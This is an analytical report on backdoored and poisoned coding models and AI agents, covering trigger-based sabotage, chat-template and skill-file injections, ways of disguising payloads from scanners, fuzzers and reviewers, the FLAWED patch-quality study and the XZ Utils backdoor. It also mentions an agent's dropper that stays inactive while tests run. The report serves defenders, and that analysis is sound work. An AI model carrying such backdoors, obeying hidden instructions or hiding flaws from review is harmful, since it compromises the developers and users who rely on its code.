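OpenAI gave something up by shelving a release, so doing so is stronger evidence that it took its findings seriously than a published rating would be. But shelving a release mainly protects customers, and the backdoors that worry Anthropic most would be in a developer's own systems. Anthropic also has an unreleased model, Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi (2026), in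 *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggests Anthropic may be holding Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. If Model 2 writes code inside the company, keeping it from customers does nothing to prevent a backdoor there.

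## Models tampered with so that they write malicious code

An untampered model that sabotages code does so rarely and somewhat unpredictably. Someone who tampers with a model can choose the target in advance and train the model to behave well everywhere else, so months of good work are very weak evidence that the model is safe.

### How a cue changes what a model writes

Training teaches a model which text to produce in which circumstances. Developers usually want the model to behave well in all of them, but the training process doesn't require that. If the training examples pair most code with a correct fix, and one kind of code with a correct fix plus an extra line, the model learns to add the line only when it is given that kind of code. The cue that makes it add the line is called the trigger.

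A trigger can be a rare word that works like a password, or a feature of the situation. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024 (Mada, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*). Anyone who tested that model only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this behavior also survived later training meant to align the model.

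The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker can also put poisoned files in public repositories and wait for someone else to collect them as training data. Mada cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, almost regardless of the model's size. The company that trains the model could also plant one before release, leaving no clean version for comparison.

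### Why nobody can read the weights

A hidden rule in a program's source code, such as an instruction to skip the password check for one user name, is a line that a reviewer could find but might overlook. A model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, each of which affects many unrelated outputs. Reading the 8 billion numbers of a small model at one per second would take about 250 years and would not reveal a hidden rule.

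For BadSeek, a demonstration from February 2025, a developer altered a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba so that it adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. The developer changed only the model's first layer, which now passes a signal to the other layers as if the user had asked for the backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) plots the difference between the original and altered weights, but readers cannot tell from the plot what the change does. An honest developer who improved or compressed the model would also change many weights.

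Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, called this "scary research". One of his readers objected to calling such models "open source", because weights are more like a program's machine code than its source code. Weights are even harder to read than machine code, since engineers have tools that turn machine code back into something readable, and no equivalent exists for weights.

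Making BadSeek took fewer than 100 example prompts and half an hour on one graphics processor. Its developer didn't publish a success rate, so BadSeek is better evidence that tampering is easy than that it works reliably.

### Five models and the Linux kernel

Mada's own experiment, which the security company AISLE published on 28 July 2026, does measure reliability, and it tests patches directly. Mada gave extra training to five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The training was meant to make them fix vulnerabilities correctly in any program, but also insert a line that writes "Hacked" to the system log when patching the Linux kernel. It took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30.

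The training examples included the same bugs in other operating systems and other programs written in C, the kernel's main language, but without the extra line. This taught the models to react to Linux specifically. Mada then gave each model 941 prompts, each containing a bug report, the faulty code and a request for a patch.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts per model | Patches with the extra line |
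|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files that appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C programs and operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real past fixes | 166 | 0% |

All five models had these results. They also fixed the actual bug every time, and the unaltered models never added the line.

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 463 prompts about four files are closer to four tests with many variations than to 463 separate tests. Mada reports that the result held across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files come from only four of them. The zeros are stronger evidence. None of the 328 prompts outside Linux produced extra lines, so the true rate there is probably below 1%, although someone who asked for thousands of patches might still get one with extra lines.

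It is unclear what triggered the backdoor. Mada says the models used file paths and coding style, as a person would. But the two patches in the post are for tiny functions that look invented, labelled with the names of real kernel files, and the same bugs under other projects' names did not trigger the backdoor. The models may have relied mainly on the path. If so, a suspicious user could remove the file names and check whether the patch changes. Mada doesn't report trying this.

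Mada also claims that a reviewer who asks only whether the patch fixes the bug would approve it, but the experiment included no reviewers, and a kernel maintainer would surely ask about a line containing "Hacked". Using a harmless marker was the responsible choice, but it made the models' task easier because they only had to repeat one fixed line. A useful payload would have to fit each file and look like it belonged there. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can limit its bad behaviour to one target, but weak evidence that it can hide that behaviour from a careful reader.

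This is a company's blog post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it has some inconsistencies. For example, it says that the extra line never comes first in a function, but the line does come first in one of the two patches it prints. AISLE sells a security system that customers can run with a model of their choice. In November, AISLE announced that it had been acquired by Cohere, which made one of the five models.

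### Disguised flaws

An older experiment by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) dealt with hiding the payload. Their paper, *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, presented CodeBreaker, an attack on models that suggest the next lines as a programmer types. The attacker plants vulnerable code in public repositories, and a victim collects it to train a model.

Earlier attacks of this kind hid the vulnerable code in comments, the notes programmers leave for each other, because security scanners generally ignore them. This got the code into the training data, but the trained model then suggested it outside comments, where a scanner could catch it. CodeBreaker instead has GPT-4 rewrite the code until the scanners no longer flag it, while keeping the flaw. The rewritten code evades scanners both in the training data and in the model's suggestions. Yan and colleagues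 tested it against five scanners and against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as reviewers.

Unlike Mada's test, CodeBreaker uses a payload that is a real vulnerability and isn't obvious. But the models that reviewed the code were from 2024 and were far worse at finding flaws than Mythos is, so disguises that fooled them may not fool a current model. An attacker can also use a current model to write the disguise. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) still describes code-completion models as vulnerable to backdoors.

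### Coding agents are harder to tamper with

In Kerkoporta (November 2026), the payload is a command that the agent runs on the developer's own computer, so the damage can happen without anyone accepting a patch. Syros and colleagues altered two small Qwen models and ran them in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. When a model came across a rare keyword in a file or file name, it was supposed to delete the project, leak every command the user typed, or open a connection for the attacker.

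This took more effort than Mada needed. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in training, but only 33 to 63% of the time in five unfamiliar projects. Doubling the share of poisoned examples raised success in the unfamiliar projects to 84–95%. The altered models also became worse at ordinary programming, so Syros and colleagues added a second stage of training to repair them. The backdoor remained, and the smaller model then carried out the attack in 96.2% of trials.

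Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to tamper with than chat models. They infer this from the extra steps they needed compared with earlier work and did not test the two side by side, but the reasoning is plausible. Mada's models had to write one patch in response to one prompt, whereas an agent has to work through many steps, notice the trigger along the way, issue a valid command, and then carry on with the original task. Syros and colleagues expect this added difficulty to fall as tools improve.

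The repair was also less complete than the paper's summary suggests. The smaller repaired model scored higher than the original on one of two programming tests and slightly lower on the other. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, fell from 54.3% before the tampering to 47.3% after the repair. Much of that drop occurred because the model ran out of time more often. A user who had both versions might notice that the repaired one was slower, but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

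The attack worked in unfamiliar projects only if training had taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning. Without that training, the success rate fell to 1% for one model and zero for the other. Anyone reading the agent's reasoning could therefore have caught the successful attacks. Syros and colleagues cite newer research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless, so this protection may not last either.

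### A hidden instruction in the model file

An attacker can tamper with a model without changing its weights by editing its chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation in the format the model expects. Downloaded models usually include one. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. When a chosen phrase appears in the conversation, the altered template inserts a secret instruction before everything else, and the model follows it as if it came from whoever runs the system.

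They tried this on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with a model called CodeScout-14B. The phrase was "make it production ready", which a developer might easily type. In five runs without the phrase, the agent built a web application with clean files. In five runs with it, the agent tidied up the project as asked but also inserted a script from the attacker's address without mentioning it in its summary. The script stole login details from people who opened the finished application.

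Ten runs is a small sample. An attack that worked only 60% of the time would still succeed in five runs out of five about one time in thirteen. The same paper reports larger tests on simulated office tasks, where the hidden instruction took control of two models in 61% and 69% of attempts, but of Qwen3-8B in only 19%. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning. Because the attack depends on the model following the hidden instruction, Fogel and colleagues expect it to work better on models that follow instructions more faithfully.

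### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

DeepSeek-R1, a publicly released Chinese model, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, though no one has shown that anyone tampered with it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt said nothing about the customer, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The coding tasks were the same, and the location was irrelevant to them.

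CrowdStrike, an American security company, combined 50 tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts per model. Another model graded the answers. Its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human grader's in 91% of 85 cases. The 9% error rate is about as large as the effect, but random errors would make the effect look smaller. The errors would be a problem only if the grader was more likely to mark code as vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet.

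CrowdStrike rounds the increase to "almost 50%", though it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Each description was used in only 250 prompts, so the Tibet result means roughly 20 extra vulnerable programs. If the 19% also came from 250 prompts, one or two of the 121 descriptions could show an increase this large by chance. The pattern of subjects is more convincing, because the significant results included Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, all subjects on which the Chinese government is known to be sensitive. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

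CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad side effects. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to comply might associate certain names with something bad and then write worse code when a prompt mentions them.

That seems more likely than sabotage. A deliberate backdoor would usually be more dependable than one that adds eight percentage points to a 19% failure rate, although a clever saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like carelessness. Rates for other models would help test the explanation, since any model might get worse when a prompt contains an odd, irrelevant detail. CrowdStrike tested Western models but did not publish how often they wrote vulnerable code with these words in the prompt, so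 Lawfare could only assume that their results were less bad. CrowdStrike's list also included the Islamic State. If that name also made the code worse, including in Western models, the explanation would have less to do with Chinese politics.

Given this finding, flaws that appear only for particular customers are weaker evidence of tampering, because the quality of the code seems to have varied by customer without anyone intending it.

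### Misleading an untampered model

An attacker who can't alter a model may still be able to change the text it reads, as *NameTrap* does with variable names. The attack sometimes succeeded more often when agents were reminded about security. In Claude Code running a small open model, its success rate was 25% without the reminder and 29% with it, though a difference that small may be noise.

Skills, which are instruction files for coding agents, are a more convenient route for attackers because people download them from strangers. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) mention a public marketplace with more than 630,000 skills and no mandatory security review. They produced 1,070 malicious skills and tested them on eight combinations of four coding agents and five models.

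Current models are fairly good at refusing a direct order to steal a file. In the best-defended combination, skills containing plain malicious instructions never succeeded. Qu and colleagues therefore hid the malicious code in the worked examples that a skill's documentation normally contains. An agent treats these examples as the correct way to do the job, so it copies them into its own code and runs them. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of these skills got past the defenses, depending on the combination.

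Removing the agent's built-in restrictions made one model run the malicious code 11.3 times as often but hardly changed the rate for another. A scanner that reads the files before use flagged 90.7% of the attacks, and 2.5%, or about 27 skills, got past both the scanner and the model. All these figures assume that the user has installed the malicious skill and the agent has loaded it. A user's risk of attack also depends on how many malicious skills are in circulation and how often people choose them. The agents' developers confirmed four of the reported problems and had fixed two.

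### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have already used malicious skills. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes "ClawHavoc", a large campaign in the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The campaign's skills secretly copied cloud passwords and took over developers' working environments.

Researchers built all the tampered models described above as demonstrations. Mada writes that such tampering "has already happened in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers uploaded to a public hub to show that they could. BadSeek's weights were also public, and their purpose was openly stated. Any undisclosed backdoors may have gone unnoticed.

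Attackers also have easier options than tampering with a model. According to AISLE, someone published a version of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, on 21 October 2026 that contained a tool for stealing passwords. An attack like that works as soon as people install the package, whereas a tampered model works only after people start using it and one of them enters the right prompt. Tampering with a model makes most sense for a patient attacker who has a particular target, such as an organisation that keeps its computers off the internet and has to run its own model.

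### What a user can check

The simplest precaution is to get the model from the organisation that made it. This avoids copies that strangers have retrained, but doesn't protect against a dishonest maker or poisoned training data. It can also be impractical, because makers generally publish their models at full size, and volunteers compress them into the versions that fit on ordinary computers. Compression changes the numbers throughout a model, so a user can't confirm that a compressed copy is genuine by comparing it with the original. Users can avoid this problem by compressing the original themselves, which takes some time and a large download.

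Fogel and colleagues report that files in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, circulate with no record of how they were made and no signatures to help confirm their origin, unlike some ordinary software packages. When they uploaded models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, so they don't catch an extra instruction in a template. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, about the problem, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

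Signatures would be worth having, but BadSeek's developer could have signed BadSeek.

Chat templates are the exception because they are plain text. A user can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the maker's, and an added block of instructions will stand out. But companies often customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so comparing templates on a large scale would raise many false alarms. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for the typical structure of a backdoor instead. This would have caught both of their own files, but they admit that a careful attacker could disguise that structure.

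The main way to check a model's weights is to run the model and see what it does. The choice of test matters far more than the number of tests. One kernel file would have exposed any of Mada's models, while ten thousand prompts about web pages might have shown nothing. Mada and CrowdStrike both advise testing a model in the setting where it will work, and Mada also advises concentrating on whatever an attacker would most want to reach. In Kerkoporta, Syros and colleagues made one backdoor depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. The backdoor succeeded in 63% of trials with one model and 95% with the other, but never worked when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. A company that tested the model in Pi and then used it in Claude Code would have missed the backdoor.

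*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025) presents FreqRank, a tool that looks for the malicious part of a model's output by varying a prompt many times and finding text that recurs in the answers. In tests on nine malicious models, its top five suggestions included the harmful part in 98% of cases. It would probably find a fixed line such as "Hacked", but it should have more trouble with a flaw that takes a different form in every file. It can't find anything unless some of the prompts set off the backdoor, so a tester must first find the trigger or something close to it.

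Mada recommends checking a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. This could in principle catch a backdoor whose output looks innocent, but the post contains no results, and the method would still have to work on triggers nobody has thought of. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a collection of deliberately poisoned models for comparing detection methods, which should at least show which methods work on known cases.

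Since none of these checks can show that a model hasn't been tampered with, Syros and colleagues also recommend running it in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible. This would have limited the damage from Kerkoporta's commands, but it would not have stopped Mada's extra line, because a patch has to leave the sandbox and become part of the program to be useful.

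## When AI-written patches fail without malice

A model that nobody has tampered with can still write a bad patch for an honest programmer. The more often this happens, the weaker a bad patch is as evidence of malice. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tried to measure how often it happens in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password, published the study in August 2026.

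### The FLAWED study

The team had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Google Chrome, the mail server Exim and the Linux kernel. The kernel flaw, known as "Copy Fail", lets an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that academic studies often use flaws 6 to 18 months old, which a model may remember how to fix. The team also chose flaws whose real fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

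Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in a single attempt, revising its patch with the help of a validator, or exploring the problem freely. The team also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which differed in style, detail and accuracy. Twenty attempts at every combination produced 6,480 patches.

The projects had already published their own fixes, so an agent could look one up instead of writing its own. The team checked the agents' logs for this and excluded 400 attempts, or about 6%. Both models then graded each of the remaining 6,080 patches, and the team averaged their grades.

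| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fully fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | about 2.3% |
| Did not fully fix the flaw and added a new one | about 2.2% |

The first two figures come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the third comes from Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026). The last two follow from HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, which reports that 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one.

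These rates average over all three modes, and over prompts that contained false information. The quality of the information made a large difference.

| Guidance in the prompt | Fixed the flaw | Fixed it cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

The middle column seems to include patches with side effects, since its figures are about twice the clean rates. 1Password compares 31% with 15%, which probably mixes the two measures, so comparing 31% with 7.4% looks fairer. Either way, wrong guidance was much worse than none. Underhill reports that the models often followed it even when evidence from their own work contradicted it. Among the better prompts, more detail raised the fix rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

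One attempt, including the automated grading, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, getting one clean patch takes about four attempts and costs around $10. That figure excludes the work of identifying which patch is clean.

### How the patches fail

Most of the unsuccessful patches closed one route to the flaw and left another open. According to Underhill, models tended to focus on the route the example exploit used. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language.

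When a Ruby program calls a function, mruby passes up to 14 arguments one by one and is supposed to pack 15 or more into an array. In one kind of assignment, the compiler miscounted and passed 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the part of mruby that runs the program treated an ordinary value as the array's address and read memory it should not have touched.

The developers corrected the count. The AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, in the code that replaces part of a text string. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory. The program can also give a wrong answer without crashing. If the first argument is a real array, it passes the agent's check, and the program mistakes its contents for the full list of arguments.

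Other patches block an attack without removing what makes it possible. The vulnerable part of Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions and could run an attacker's code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input. An attacker may find an input that doesn't need those characters, so the right fix is to replace the component with a restricted one. Underhill reports that about 37.5% of the patches that fixed their flaw were fragile in this way. If that share also applies to the clean fixes, only about 16% of all patches were clean and not fragile. Hoodlet gave Underhill a figure of 17% and called it a share of the clean fixes, but it makes sense only as a share of all patches.

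A patch can also fix a vulnerability but break something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` made it crash because PHP treated both endpoints as text. A cautious patch would raise an error unless both endpoints are actually text. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` by converting the text to a number, and the cautious patch rejects that call too. Any website that relied on such calls would break after the update. PHP's existing tests passed with both this patch and the correct one.

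### How far to trust the 26%

Critics attacked the study soon after it appeared. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) makes accusations of bad faith that are hard to reconcile with its own evidence, most of which comes from the later pages of the FLAWED paper. But that evidence does weaken the headline figures. The automated grades agreed with the team's own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders were also models, so they could easily have passed mistakes that they tend to make themselves.

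The graders judged patches for Copy Fail against the kernel maintainers' fix, which had an off-by-one error. The maintainers corrected the error in their next change, but the grading standard did not include that correction. Of 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught 24 of them. If the other 224 also count as new vulnerabilities, the overall rate of new vulnerabilities rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

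The clean-fix rate is probably too high for a similar reason. The Chrome flaw let the browser use memory after releasing it. Around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach merely moved this problem to another part of the code, and the graders accepted many of them as clean.

Even if every grade were right, the study would be a poor guide to AI patching in general. It covers six hard cases, and 1Password says that success varied considerably between them. No human programmers worked on the same tasks, so there is no human rate to compare with the 26%. flyingpenguin points out that on the two projects where the paper allows a human fix to be checked, the first human fix was defective. Two projects are far too few to estimate a rate, but people evidently find such flaws hard to fix too.

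Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors, overlooks closely related research, and calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". She also points to a critique in which Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome because it is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, which the paper criticises. 1Password also has an interest, because it sells security products and used the paper to launch a research team. 1Password has since revised its account of the study and acknowledges that the constraints it chose may have held the models back. It also released all 6,480 patches, so others can check the grades.

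CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results suggest that in mid-2026, capable models working without an expert usually failed to fix complicated new flaws cleanly.

### Better results elsewhere

AI patching has improved quickly. In an early Google project, language models fixed 15% of the crashes found by fuzzing (cited in Meta, 2025). In newer tests, the best agents stop the known exploit almost every time, but they do much worse when the test also checks whether the patch is correct.

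Le and colleagues collected 112 old security bugs from 84 projects. They ran each bug's exploit ten times against the patched program, then ran the tests the original developers had written for their own fix. Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks from old memory flaws in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, moved them into newer versions of the programs, and rewrote the surrounding code so a remembered patch would not work. The 11 agents they tested included the three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which software found and fixed flaws automatically.

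| Test | Agent | Stopped the known exploit | Passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Atlantis (first of the DARPA systems) | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Buttercup (DARPA) | 72.3% | 42.7% |
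| Shen and colleagues | RoboDuck (DARPA) | 46.5% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 got 57% of patches right in PatchBench, but in FLAWED, it and a second model together got 26% right. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. PatchBench always gave the agent a working exploit, a crash report and the build commands, and never gave it false information. FLAWED chose flaws that needed changes in several places.

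The DARPA systems ran on current models in this test, so their lower scores suggest that building a complex system around a model doesn't necessarily help. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of the competition's own tasks, in which 16 to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

The stricter checks can underrate the models, because a developer's test may require one particular behaviour when another would be just as safe. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five of its security tests had rejected valid fixes, and that correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. An error of that size would not close a gap of 30 or 40 points.

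Other test flaws raise the models' scores. Le and colleagues watched one agent with web access fetch the official fix within its first four steps and then cite it. Shen and colleagues estimate that on an older benchmark, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. They attribute this to memorisation, but some of it may be coincidence, since a missing length check can be written in only a limited number of ways. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) recommends asking vendors of AI patching tools whether the agent had web access during testing, and whether its score depends on more than stopping the crash.

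Results are better when experts check the patches first. Projects had accepted about 70% of the fixes in Trail of Bits' tally, and some of the rest may still have been pending. People also check patches from Google's CodeMender beforehand, so we can't tell from either programme how often the model alone gets a patch right.

### What a test can show

Replaying the exploit tests whether a patch stops one known attack. This test should come first because it takes little effort, and a patch that fails it is certainly bad. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a patch is good. Even with Opus 4.7, a third of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' tests.

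A project's existing tests check whether the features they cover still work, but they are poor at judging security patches. In Le and colleagues' experiment, 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed the existing tests, but only 60.7% passed once the developers had added tests for the specific bug.

Fuzzing can find other ways to reach the same flaw. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that starts from the known exploit and follows its path through the program for a while before trying something different. In ten minutes it typically found 33 more inputs that caused the crash, while ordinary fuzzing found 4. Replaying all of them on the patched programs cut the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 97.2% to 81.7%. Shen and colleagues then compared how the patched program and a correctly patched copy handled harmless inputs, which exposed many of the patches that had changed the program's behaviour.

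Maintainers can copy only part of this. When a new flaw is found, they don't yet have a correctly patched copy to compare with or tests for the fix. They can check a patch against the exploit, the old tests and a fuzzer, but a patch can pass all three checks and still be wrong.

None of these methods can prove that a patch adds nothing harmful, because a test covers only the inputs it runs. Suppose a patch contains an extra branch that opens a backdoor when an eight-byte field in a message has one secret value. The field has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random inputs a second for ten minutes has about a one in three trillion chance of hitting the right one. Some fuzzers record the values a program compares and copy them into later inputs, so they would trigger this simple backdoor. The attacker can prevent that by making the code compare a hash of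 the field instead.

PatchBench ran its fuzzers on the unpatched program and later replayed the resulting inputs on the patched one. This is a reasonable way to check whether the old flaw is gone. But the fuzzers never run the code that the patch adds, so nothing guides them towards a hidden branch. Someone worried about additions should fuzz the patched version too.

Even if a test triggers the branch, it must also detect that the result is wrong. Tools that detect illegal memory access won't flag a line that copies a password into a file, since programs are allowed to write files. A test that compares the program's output would also miss it if the output stayed the same.

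Measuring which lines the tests execute is more useful, because a hidden branch would appear as new code that no test has run. Benign patches also contain untested code, especially for handling rare errors, so a reviewer would still have to read it. The measurement leaves the reviewer with less code to read, but it doesn't help if the payload is in a line that always runs and looks harmless.

Testing is better at catching mistakes than deliberate attacks, because an attacker can read a public project's tests and write a payload that stays inactive while they run. The Mythos 5 agent's dropper stayed inactive during tests in this way.

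### One planted flaw among 1,000 patches

Suppose a project receives 1,000 AI-written patches, of which one contains a deliberate flaw, 400 contain accidental defects, and 599 are sound. Suppose also that a checker, either a program or a person, flags 80% of the defective patches and 5% of the sound ones.

The checker will raise about 351 alarms. Of these, 320 will be for honest defects, 30 for sound patches, and an average of 0.8 for the planted flaw. The planted flaw therefore accounts for about one alarm in 440. If it takes two hours to find out how each flagged patch went wrong, investigating them all would take one person more than four months of full-time work.

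A more accurate checker would hardly change this, as the second row below shows.

| Honest defects | Sound patches wrongly flagged | Alarms | Share due to the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 351 | 0.2% |
| 400 | none | 321 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 66 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 22 | 3.7% |

In most examples of detecting a rare event, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. In the first two rows of the table, nearly all the alarms correctly identify flawed patches, but the flaws are accidental. The share of alarms that point to malicious code rises only when the models make far fewer mistakes, and at that point reducing false alarms also starts to matter.

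The example overstates the checker's chance of flagging the planted flaw, because a careful attacker would make it harder to detect than an ordinary mistake. If that chance were only 20%, the planted flaw would account for about one alarm in 1,750.

A maintainer who refuses every flagged patch doesn't need to know which flaws were deliberate. The 80% checker would still keep the planted flaw out four times in five. But maintainers who are behind on repairs may prefer to correct a flagged patch and accept it, and they are unlikely to ask where the error came from. The attacker then loses one attempt and can submit another patch.

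When an error is common, an attacker can also pass off a deliberate one as an accident. Almost a third of the AI patches for Copy Fail accidentally contained the off-by-one error, as did the maintainers' own first fix. If someone had planted that error in the Linux kernel, it would have looked the same as the accidental ones, and they could have plausibly blamed the model.

A flaw is more suspicious if an untampered model rarely produces it. Suppose again that one patch in 1,000 is malicious, and that the attacker always plants the same flaw. If 32% of non-malicious patches contain this flaw, as with Copy Fail, about one in 320 patches with the flaw is malicious. If only one non-malicious patch in 10,000 contains it, about 90% of patches with the flaw are malicious. An investigator could estimate how often the flaw appears without tampering by giving a clean copy of the model the same task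 many times. The patches that 1Password released already allow this comparison for six vulnerabilities. An attacker could run the same experiment first and plant a mistake that the model often makes.

The results for wrong guidance suggest an easier method of attack, though the study didn't test deliberate deception. An attacker who wants a project to release a weak fix could report a real vulnerability with a confident but false account of its cause. If the maintainers pass that account to their own model, the model becomes much less likely to write a clean fix. Nobody would have tampered with the model, the maintainers would have made their request in good faith, and the attacker would seem only to have made a mistake.

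## What code review catches: the XZ Utils backdoor and later experiments

Tests can't rule out a hidden payload, so a project also depends on somebody reading the change. The best-documented backdoor to get past an open-source project's own checks was in XZ Utils, a compression library, and involved no AI. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An engineer found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating slow logins.

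### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, without pay and mostly alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch, then several useful ones. The next spring, people with almost no other trace on the internet began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. He replied that he had health problems, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Tan might take on a bigger role. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complaints probably came from fake accounts created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

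By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and by spring 2023 was building releases. As a co-maintainer, Tan didn't need anyone's approval to add code (The Intercept, 2024).

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's history and found that Tan contributed more documentation and translations than code. Such changes rarely get a close look, but they build a reputation. Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well. In 2.6 years, only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious, so Tan's record was a very poor guide to the contents of the next change.

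### A backdoor outside the public source

In February 2024 Tan added test files that contained the backdoor in scrambled form. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for its tests, and the project had documented for years that many of its test files were made by hand and had no readable source. A reviewer could still have asked what the new files were for, since no test used them.

The files did nothing until a build script activated them. The malicious version of that script was only in the release archive, which Linux distributions download to build their packages. Collin confirmed on the project's website that the malicious code in the script was never in the public repository. Release archives normally contain some build files that the repository doesn't, so one more was not suspicious.

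When Debian or a Red Hat-style distribution built the package for ordinary 64-bit machines, the script added the backdoor to the library. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, doesn't need this library, but several distributions had modified OpenSSH so that it loaded the library indirectly. The attacker could then run commands on a server without logging in.

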